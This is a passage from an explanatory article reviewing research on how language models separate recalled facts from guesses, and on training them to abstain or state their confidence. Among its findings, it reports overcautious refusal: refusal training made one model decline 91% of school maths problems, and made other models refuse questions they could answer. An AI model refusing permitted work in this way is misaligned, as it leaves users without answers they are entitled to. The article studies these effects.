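They trained models with the same basic design as GPT-2 on biographies of the first 10,000 people, with 50 differently worded texts per person. They then trained them to answer questions, using 30 question-and-answer pairs for each of the first 5,000. To test detection, they took 2,000 people from the biographies and created strangers by changing their middle names. They asked about the birthplaces of both groups and checked whether five methods could separate answers about known people from answers about strangers:

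- **Perplexity** measures how improbable the model found the words of its answer.
- **Logit entropy** measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens.
- **Window entropy** measures the same spread within a short stretch of text.
- **An attention score** summarizes how the model distributed its attention across the text.
- **A linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity.

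Some of these methods worked well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ rose, and most failed at 0.9. At high ρ, the models also became more likely to answer questions about a stranger with the city associated with that person's surname, which supports the explanation that they were using the surname.

Changing only a middle name is a hard test because a model might mistake the stranger for the original person. But the same problem appeared when Wang and colleagues added the biographies to SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model already trained on ordinary text, and tested it with entirely new people. The clue does not have to be a name, either. When the researchers linked the wording of a question to a person's profession, detection by perplexity fell from near-perfect, with an AUROC of about 1, to very poor as the link grew stronger.

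Confidence stops distinguishing guesses from recall when surnames strongly predict birth cities. Suppose there are 200 possible cities and the model is almost certain about everyone it trained on. At ρ = 0, a calibrated model gives its best guess for a stranger a probability of 0.005, so even a crude threshold separates the two groups. At ρ = 0.9, it gives the surname's city a probability of just over 0.9, and slight overconfidence is enough to make it as confident about strangers as about people it trained on.

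Wang and colleagues call the answers about strangers hallucinations, but the strangers don't exist, so those answers are neither true nor false. If the program had created the strangers by the same rule as everyone else, most of the guessed cities would be right at ρ = 0.9. The experiment is therefore best understood as a test of whether detectors can separate recall from educated guesses. The detectors' failure to do so needn't trouble supporters of a confidence threshold of 0.75, because a guess that is right nine times in ten should pass. The failure is serious for those who want the model to state the basis of its answer, because the historian needs to know whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it.

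### A proof about confidence

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified model, each person is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the answer to a question is either +1 or −1. In part of the sphere, a person's position predicts the answer 99% of the time, as a surname might. In the rest, both answers are equally likely, as with an arbitrary fact.

A regression model trained on examples outputs a number f(x) for each point x. The sign of f(x) is the model's answer, and the absolute value |f(x)| is its confidence. A model that learned only the general rule would have a confidence of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 where the pattern holds and 0 elsewhere.

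Whether confidence reveals which people were in the training data depends on how the model learns:

- **A model that smooths over individuals** learns the pattern but not the people. Its confidence approaches 0.98 for everyone in the patterned region and 0 for everyone else, including people it trained on.
- **A model that only memorizes** is confident about the people it trained on and outputs 0 for everyone else. Detecting strangers is trivial, but the model can't infer anything about them.
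- **A model that memorizes and also learns the pattern** fits every training example exactly, and its average confidence about strangers in the patterned region also approaches 0.98.

Language models most resemble the last case, because people want them both to recall facts and to generalize. The theorem implies that, given enough training data, this model's answers about strangers in the patterned region will pass any confidence threshold below 0.98. In the unpatterned region, its average confidence about strangers approaches 0, so a threshold can still screen out guesses about arbitrary facts.

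The theorem doesn't cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1. Because the model fits its training examples exactly, its confidence about memorized people is 1, so a threshold of 0.99 would separate them from most strangers in this idealized setting. But the confidence scores would have to be accurate to about a hundredth, which is a lot to expect from a language model. With a weaker pattern, such as a surname that is right 85% of the time, the confidence for strangers would approach 0.70, and a threshold of 0.85 would catch many guesses that a threshold of 0.6 would miss.

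The proof applies to a kind of regression that approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, not to GPT-5 answering questions in English. It also concerns only confidence, so it doesn't show that internal probes must fail. But it does show that better calibration alone wouldn't separate guesses from recalled facts, because some guesses deserve high confidence. In the patterned region, guesses with a confidence of 0.98 are right 99% of the time.

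### Refusing the wrong people

If detectors can't separate strangers from known people, a developer might still hope to train the model to do so. Refusal fine-tuning is further training on examples that answer unknown questions with "I don't know". Wang and colleagues mixed such examples about strangers into the question-and-answer stage of training. They tested models of about 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known people and 5,000 new strangers. The strangers' names followed the same distribution as the known people's, so the models couldn't succeed by learning to refuse certain names.

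Strengthening the surname pattern (raising ρ) made the models guess more often about strangers and answer fewer questions correctly about people they had learned about. Larger models had the same problem. Almost all of the lost accuracy on known people came from the models saying "I don't know" rather than giving wrong answers.

One would expect this if the models had trouble telling the two groups apart. In the training data, the same surname sometimes appeared with an answer and sometimes with "I don't know", and only memory of the full name could show which was appropriate. Training a model to decline questions about one attribute also didn't help it decline questions about the others.

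These results come from one training recipe. The researchers kept refusals at 12% of the fine-tuning data in their detailed tests of which attributes to include, so covering more attributes left fewer examples for each. Another mixture might do better, but adding examples can't help much unless the model has some internal difference to learn from. The detection results suggest that this difference shrinks as ρ grows.

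### Familiar names and real facts

Real facts don't come with a known ρ. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much each wrong answer depended on the name of the question's subject. They asked two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 questions drawn from Wikidata, a database of facts connected to Wikipedia. After each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed. They classed the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers.

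In one example, a model wrongly says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and that city often appear together. By contrast, if it picks Portland as the birthplace of an unknown person named Brenda Johnston, it is relying on little more than Portland being a city.

Of Llama's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 (16%) were associated errors. Existing detectors could barely separate these errors from right answers, with AUROCs of roughly 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. After refusal training, models declined 82% of the questions that had produced other errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated errors.

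Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, they made up 1% of all Llama's answers, and other errors made up 94%. For the most-viewed, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were the kind that detectors miss. This fits the Karpathy example, where a familiar name led the model to give a plausible but wrong answer.

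Saynova and colleagues found clear differences between recall and heuristics. The apparent conflict with these results probably comes from the choice of subjects. The heuristic answers in their study were about invented names, for which a model has no specific information stored, while the associated errors were mostly about people and things the model had encountered often. In both studies, internal activity distinguished familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones better than it did right answers from wrong ones.

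However, Cheang and colleagues counted every right answer as recall, and some were probably educated guesses. Some of the overlap between associated errors and "recalled" facts may therefore come from comparing wrong guesses with right ones.

To test larger models, Wang and colleagues turned to SimpleQA. They asked each model every question ten times and took the most common answer. They then looked up the people, places and other entities in the question and the answer, and measured how often these appeared in the same Wikipedia articles:

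overlap = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

The researchers divided the questions into five groups by overlap. As overlap increased, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, rated their own confidence higher, and each model's ten answers agreed more. On the two smaller models, the researchers could also test detectors that need access to the model's probabilities or internal activity. These got worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group.

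When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the association was 0.0785, about eight times the overlap with the academy. Even Adve's name overlapped more with the association (0.0006) than with the academy (0.0002). The model seems to have fallen back on an organization often associated with her profession.

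Overlap is only a proxy for the surname link that the researchers controlled in their first experiment. A model can also learn the fact itself from articles that mention both the person and the right answer, so higher confidence with higher overlap could reflect better recall as well as stronger guessing. The decline in detection is better evidence because it reflects how well the methods separate right answers from wrong ones within each group. Even then, a low score doesn't mean that the guesses were bad, since a guess that follows a real correlation can be right.

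### Ignorance and failed recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models had stored most of the Wikipedia facts they failed to recall. For such facts, another attempt at recall may be better than an educated guess or "I don't know."

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tried to separate errors caused by ignorance from errors on questions the model can answer. They asked three open models each question six times, taking the model's top choice once and sampling five more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers were wrong, they classed the question as unknown. If all six were right, they classed it as known and asked it again with a different introduction to see whether the model would get it wrong. They left out questions with mixed results.

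The models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong under the new conditions. Error rates were highest when several wrong answers came before the question. Even when instructed to be factual and precise, the models got 4% to 12% wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the arctic fox after that instruction.

The researchers tried to correct the errors by adding a further instruction to answer factually, whatever problems the surrounding text might have. This fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and the conditions, but only 1–3% of those on unknown questions. Using the models' internal activity, simple classifiers could also partly distinguish the two types of error. Models therefore seem to carry some sign of whether they have a fact, even when they answer wrongly.

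That sign may not separate recalled facts from good guesses, because both can pass the test for knowledge. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that guesses from our chemist's surname would almost always answer "Italian". If he was Italian, all six answers would be right about 95% of the time, and the question would count as known even though the model recalled nothing about him.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, rely on rewording instead. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again in different words, with different instructions and with different sampling settings, taking care not to add any hints. They sort the original error into one of three categories:

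- **Semantic illusion:** at least one of the variants produces the right answer, so the knowledge appears to be accessible.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant produces the right answer, but the model expresses doubt at least once.
- **Confabulation:** every variant produces a wrong answer without any expression of doubt.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The table shows how often each category occurred and how well the seven uncertainty-based methods handled it, with and without an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if unsure.

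| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 36% | 50% | 31% |
| Corrected, no invitation | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Corrected, with invitation | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |

The invitation moved most confabulations into the category of expressed uncertainty. This is some of the best evidence that models have a usable sign of ignorance, because they expressed doubt about most of the questions they never got right. They may not have expressed doubt reliably, since one doubtful reply among many variants was enough to change the category. Detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained.

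Methods that read a model's internal activity did better on confabulations than methods that relied on its wording or on disagreement between its answers. Tan and colleagues had also found that internal activity could reveal errors that a model repeated every time. Internal signs can therefore be useful, but the failures in Wang and colleagues' experiment show that they weaken when a strong pattern makes the answer for a stranger resemble the answer for someone the model has learned about.

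Kim and colleagues treat a right answer under any variant as evidence of accessible knowledge, but when a fact has few possible answers, a right answer may be luck. Suppose the chemist was Swiss and the model gives "Swiss" a probability of 0.05. If ten variants acted like ten independent samples, at least one would produce "Swiss" about 40% of the time, and the error would count as a semantic illusion. In their data, Gemma answered the typical question in this category correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and Llama in 13%. The models may have recalled some of these answers with difficulty and guessed others.

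Their categories also apply only to wrong answers, so a classifier trained on such labels would treat a correct guess as knowledge. To build a detector for the historian, researchers would need correct answers that they know are guesses. They can get these from invented populations like Wang and colleagues', where they control both what the model learned and how well a surname predicts the answer.

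## Does training teach a model when to abstain or how sure to sound?

A developer can use a model's signs of doubt to filter its answers without changing the model. The developer can also use them to retrain the model so that it abstains or indicates its confidence on its own.

Both approaches reduce wrong answers, but that doesn't prove that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong. A model that declined half of all questions at random would also give about half as many wrong answers. In experiments so far, training has often made models answer better, and it can make them express doubt more accurately. But a good filter picks out bad answers about as well as a model trained to abstain.

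### Filtering the answers of an unchanged model

Selective prediction leaves the model's parameters as they are. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers every question, and a scoring method gives each answer a confidence score.
2. The developer does the same for held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in training.
3. The developer picks a threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on the held-out questions. If 200 of 500 answers score above 0.8 and 180 of those are right, a threshold of 0.8 gives a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 10%.
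4. In use, the system shows the answers that score above the threshold and replaces the rest with "I don't know".

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to compute the scores. The simplest is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The fourth score comes from a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

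Recalibrating on held-out questions matters because raw scores can be badly misleading. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) applied P(True) to the open model Qwen3-14B on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, and averaged the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. With raw scores, the filter let through 71% of the answers, and 36% of those were wrong. After the scores were recalibrated on 500 held-out trivia questions, it let through 20%, and 23% of those were wrong.

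The recalibrated filter did much worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. It let through 11% of the answers, and 64% of those were wrong. A threshold is only reliable for questions like the ones the developer used to set it, so one set on trivia may not work for questions about the nationalities of obscure chemists. But the developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

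### Relabeling unknown questions

Refusal fine-tuning moves the decision to abstain inside the model. Early examples from 2024 include R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version of R-Tuning for comparison with their own method. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times.
2. If at least one reply is right, keep the right answer as the label. Otherwise, change the label to "I don't know".
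3. Train the model to reproduce the labels.

These labels record whether the model ever produced the right answer, not whether it had the fact. For example, a model might recall neither of two chemists with Italian surnames, one Italian and one Swiss. Wei and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely answers. With those settings, a model that gives "Italian" a probability of 0.85 for each chemist would say "Italian" all 256 times for both. Training on the labels would then teach it to answer "Italian" for the first and "I don't know" for the second, although it knows equally little about them.

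Birthdays cause the opposite problem. A model that picks dates at random has about an even chance of guessing the right one at least once in 256 tries. So about half of the birthdays it guesses this way would count as known, and training would teach it to state them.

This training can also make a model decline questions it can answer. Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It declined 91% of them and answered 2.4% correctly, down from 83% before the training. In Wang and colleagues' invented populations, refusal training also made models decline questions about people they had learned about.

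### Labels that stop being true

If a training question asks where Marie Curie was born, "Warsaw" is a correct label for any model, but "I don't know" is correct only while the model being trained lacks the fact. If the model later learns it, the "I don't know" label becomes false, and further training on that label teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to a question it can answer.

Labels that record which questions a model gets right can easily go out of date when the model is trained on other questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models purely for accuracy, the share of right answers on separate test questions rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. The problem is worse if a developer reuses the labels for a larger model, which can probably answer many questions that the smaller one couldn't.

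An "I don't know" label can become wrong even for the model it was collected from. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models recall more of their stored facts when they can reason first, so labels based on immediate answers would often be wrong once the model can reason.

Labels that keep the right answer can also go out of date, because further training can erase old facts, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. Such a label then trains the model to state a fact it no longer has.

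### Rewarding abstention during training

In reinforcement learning, the model replies to a question, a grader scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This doesn't require fixed labels about what the model knows. In TruthRL, a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. The training algorithm compares several replies to the same question and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely.

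Suppose the model replies twice to the question about the chemist's birthday, once with a wrong date and once with "I don't know". If everything except a right answer earns −1, the two replies tie and the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL's rewards, abstaining earns 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. If the model later learns the date and most of its replies are right, the average rises above 0 and abstaining becomes less likely.

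Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a factual test, then tested it on separate CRAG questions and three other sets of factual questions. The table shows averages across the four test sets when the model had no documents to consult. The last column shows the selective risk, calculated from those averages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
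| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning without credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made Llama abstain about equally often. After R-Tuning, the answers Llama still gave were no more reliable than before, so it had learned to abstain more but not which questions to abstain on. TruthRL, by contrast, removed more than half of the wrong answers and very few right ones. R-Tuning did better with Qwen 2.5 7B, where selective risk fell from 73% to 54%, but that model then attempted only 21% of the questions, down from 84%.

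Another experiment gave Llama documents to consult and used only CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them, while models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them wrongly. This is fairly good evidence of selective abstention, since the same model abstained on only 24% of questions in the full test.

One variant added labels to TruthRL and gave the model a point for saying "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times before training. On average, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2 points. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to labels going out of date as the model's knowledge changes.

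TruthRL's rewards correspond to a confidence threshold of 0.5. In theory, a developer could raise the threshold to 0.75 by giving half a point for abstaining, or lower it to 0.25 by deducting half a point. When Wei and colleagues tried this on CRAG, the abstention rate ranged from 15% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues made the same changes with three models and three tests. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. Training therefore doesn't reliably produce the threshold that the rewards imply.

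### When a model learns to abstain on everything

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain every time. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining. With c set to 0.4 and a standard training algorithm, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every math problem in its training set.

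This happens because the training signal fades as one kind of reply takes over. Suppose the model abstains 99% of the time and is right 1% of the time. Doubling its share of right answers to 2% would raise its expected reward by only 0.006, so training hardly pushes it in that direction. Arora and colleagues avoid this by maximizing a different quantity:

(1 − c) · log P(right) + c · log(1 − P(wrong))

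When c is 0.4, the same doubling adds 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42. The push toward right answers therefore stays strong even when they have become rare.

Suppose a model that attempts a given question is right with probability p. If p is at least c, this quantity is highest when the model always attempts the question. If p is lower, the logarithms make it highest when the model attempts the question a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. For example, if c is 0.75 and p is 0.45 for the chemist's decade of birth, the model should still guess about 45% of the time (0.25/0.55), whereas a strict threshold would have it always abstain.

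Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution and stated the level in each question. The levels ranged from an instruction to always attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But the model was right on at most 20.9% of the problems to begin with, so at least a third of the answers it still gave under the most cautious instruction were wrong.

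Learning when to stop can also help a model succeed. The researchers trained another model to play Minesweeper and gave it partial credit for avoiding mines without clearing the board. With c at 0.5, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained without partial credit won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. The researchers suggest that safer moves lead to positions that are easier to win from.

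These results may not carry over to missing facts. When working on a mathematics problem, a model can detect that its calculation has gone wrong or that it lacks a technique, and the trained models often reported these problems in their output before abstaining. A guess from a surname involves no failed calculation, so the model may have no similar signal to abstain.

### Training a model to state its confidence

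Reinforcement learning can also train a model to attach a probability to each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has an 85% chance of being right that the chemist was Italian. Its reward then depends on the confidence it states:

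| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.66 |
| 85% | 0.9775 | −0.7225 | 0.7225 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.70 |

If p is the true chance of being right and q is the confidence the model states, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence doesn't help, because the reward is zero.

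Some scoring rules reward honest confidence but lack this second property. Suppose a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared gap. If the model's guess at the chemist's decade of birth has a 45% chance of being right and it states that confidence honestly, its expected reward is about −0.24. It would get a higher reward, 0, by naming a decade that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

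RLCR never gives the model a reason to abstain, since even an honest guess at a birthday has a very small positive expected reward. It therefore fits the view that a model should state its guess along with its uncertainty. A developer who wants abstention can add a confidence threshold afterwards, but in their mathematics tests, Arora and colleagues found that this gave fewer right answers at a given error rate than training the model to abstain.

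Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained the model on questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples so it often lacked the evidence it needed. On similar questions, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be right. The RLCR model was almost as accurate, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. Its confidence scores were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, while the other model's scored 0.50, no better than chance.

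The benefit was smaller on six other tests, including trivia and obscure facts. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with accuracy training alone and 0.40 before either kind of training. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the RLCR-trained model's confidence in competing answers still often added up to more than 100%, as if it were 70% sure that the chemist was Italian and 50% sure that he was Swiss.

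Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the accuracy-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its gap on the original kind of question fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had a gap of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

### Training the wording of a hedge

RLCR needs questions with known answers, whereas a developer can train hedged wording without them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do this in five steps:

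1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from the share of its other sampled answers that don't contradict it.
4. Add a matching phrase, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

They then train the model on the hedged answers. They sample from the model's own probabilities without lowering the temperature, because a lower temperature would make a good guess look more certain than it is. If the model gives "Italian" a probability of 0.85, it should learn to say that the chemist was "very likely" Italian.

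Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on about 5,700 factual questions, with ten samples for each. They scored faithfulness on the scale Yona and colleagues use, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. Training raised the largest model's score from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the same model, which has 13 billion parameters, to express its uncertainty without this training gave 0.58. The trained model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

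High faithfulness didn't always produce sensible answers. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, for example, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. The researchers assigned "impossible" to any confidence up to 0.1 and "almost impossible" to confidence from 0.1 to 0.2, and these two phrases appeared in 54% of the model's answers to the main test. For the chemist's birthday, the scheme would produce something like "It is impossible that he was born on 3 July", which denies a date the model has no reason to rule out. "I don't know" would be more useful to someone who asks for a fact.

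The training also leaves the model's beliefs as they were, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently wrong model will stay confidently wrong.

### Better abstention or better answers?

A model trained to abstain can make fewer errors either because it abstains on the right questions or because it answers better. Zhang and colleagues compare methods at the same coverage to separate these effects.

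Training a model to abstain can lower its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. A version of the model trained to abstain also declines 30 questions, 24 of which it would originally have got wrong, but the training has also corrected 5 of the other 16 errors. It makes 11 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 16%. Its whole advantage over the filter comes from those 5 corrected answers.

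Zhang and colleagues used TruthRL to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained were ones they had got wrong before training. When the researchers instead filtered the original models' answers by semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%. With a simple filter based on word probabilities, it was 59.5%. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to withhold, and its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

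The models had therefore learned more than general caution, but most of the information they used was there before the training, and a filter could extract it by sampling several answers and comparing them. R-Tuning did worse than the original models with a semantic entropy filter. At the same coverage, its average selective risk was 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the filter.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only for accuracy and filtered their answers with a probe. At matched coverage, this combination's selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. On the other two models, the combination was slightly worse on average. The combination and TruthRL therefore seem about equal, except that the filter's threshold can still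 be adjusted.

Accuracy training can weaken the uncertainty signals that a filter uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, it often reduced the AUROC of scores based on the model's probabilities or repeated answers. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who updates a model should recheck its filter.

Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-14B. They tried four versions of reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, penalized wrong ones and allowed abstention. They also trained a selector, a modified copy of the model that judges whether an answer is right, using four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, labeled right or wrong. The table compares the selector with the recalibrated P(True) filter and the best version of reinforcement learning, with results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

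| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through 50% more answers than the filter, with a much lower error rate. Its advantage held in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning results varied so much between runs that the researchers couldn't show that any of their changes to the method helped.

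On NQ-Open, always abstaining would have scored higher than any of the methods at these thresholds. Even the selector got 43% of its answers wrong. The grading sometimes rejected right answers with unexpected wording, but correcting a sample of the grades by hand didn't make the selector clearly better than abstaining. The selector had learned from trivia questions, so this is further evidence that abstention skills don't transfer reliably.

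This experiment is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. The budget was small, with 504 questions in each run, and TruthRL worked better with a different setup. Terven and colleagues also point out that if every sampled reply to a question attempts an answer, a higher penalty lowers all their scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The model therefore learns from the penalty only when it sometimes abstains.

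### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Reasoning training rewards a model for working through problems to a right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that, among models from 2024 and 2025, those with this training abstained less often on questions they couldn't answer than those without it.

Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with others that a model should answer. It covers six reasons for abstaining:

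- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. A language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

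To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. When the researchers removed necessary information from a problem, the models often invented it and gave a definite answer.

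When one model's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Larger Llama models were also little better at abstaining than smaller ones.

The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but don't abstain. Models therefore seem to fail partly because they don't act on uncertainty, and not only because they don't detect it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding right answers biases models toward definite ones. An instruction listing the situations that call for abstention made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little loss of precision.

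Different rewards may prevent this damage. Arora and colleagues trained a model to abstain using only mathematics, and it also became more cautious on AbstentionBench. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from 0.47 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. A standard Qwen model of the same size scored 0.59. Part of the trained model's increase could reflect general caution, since a model that rarely abstains can raise its F1 score just by abstaining more.

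AbstentionBench provides less evidence about educated guesses than about unanswerable questions. A question about a chemist's nationality has a definite answer, which another model may produce. A model could learn to tell from a question's wording that it omits a needed weight or makes a false assumption, and still be unable to tell whether it recalls the chemist.

### Tracing abstention to individual training examples

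Most models get part of their tendency to abstain from ordinary fine-tuning, where developers train them on example instructions and responses. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for the examples that most affect abstention. Influence functions estimate how giving an example slightly more weight would change a model's behavior. Here, the behavior was abstaining on 300 test questions, most of which had no known answer or contained a false assumption.

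For four open models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, researchers selected the training examples that should most strengthen abstention and those that should most weaken it. One example in the first group pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. One in the second group pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a vague comparison.

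The researchers then retrained each model with changes to 2.5% of its fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The models abstained on more unanswerable questions when the new responses were abstentions, and on fewer when they were answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had smaller effects in both directions.

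Abstention rose most on questions with no known answer or with a false assumption, the two kinds that the researchers had used to select the examples. It rose much less on questions of opinion and questions with missing background, which suggests that the models hadn't simply become more cautious about every kind of question. Their general abilities didn't clearly suffer. Rewriting random examples had a more even effect across the kinds of question.

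The models had therefore learned to abstain on particular kinds of question. This is more useful than general caution, but it falls short of detecting when they lack a fact. A model can recognize from the wording alone that a question about Alice's social security number is one to abstain on. But "Where was this chemist born?" is worded the same whether or not the model has the fact, so to learn when to abstain on it, the model needs training examples that match the gaps in its own knowledge.

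## How often current models guess, and whether penalties change it

Most of the models in these training experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, making them much smaller than the commercial models people use to look up facts. Outsiders can't see how developers train the commercial models, but they can count how often those models guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has done this since November 2025 with a test called AA-Omniscience.

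Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it failed to get right, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics combined. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the researchers tried them on models from many developers. Every question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

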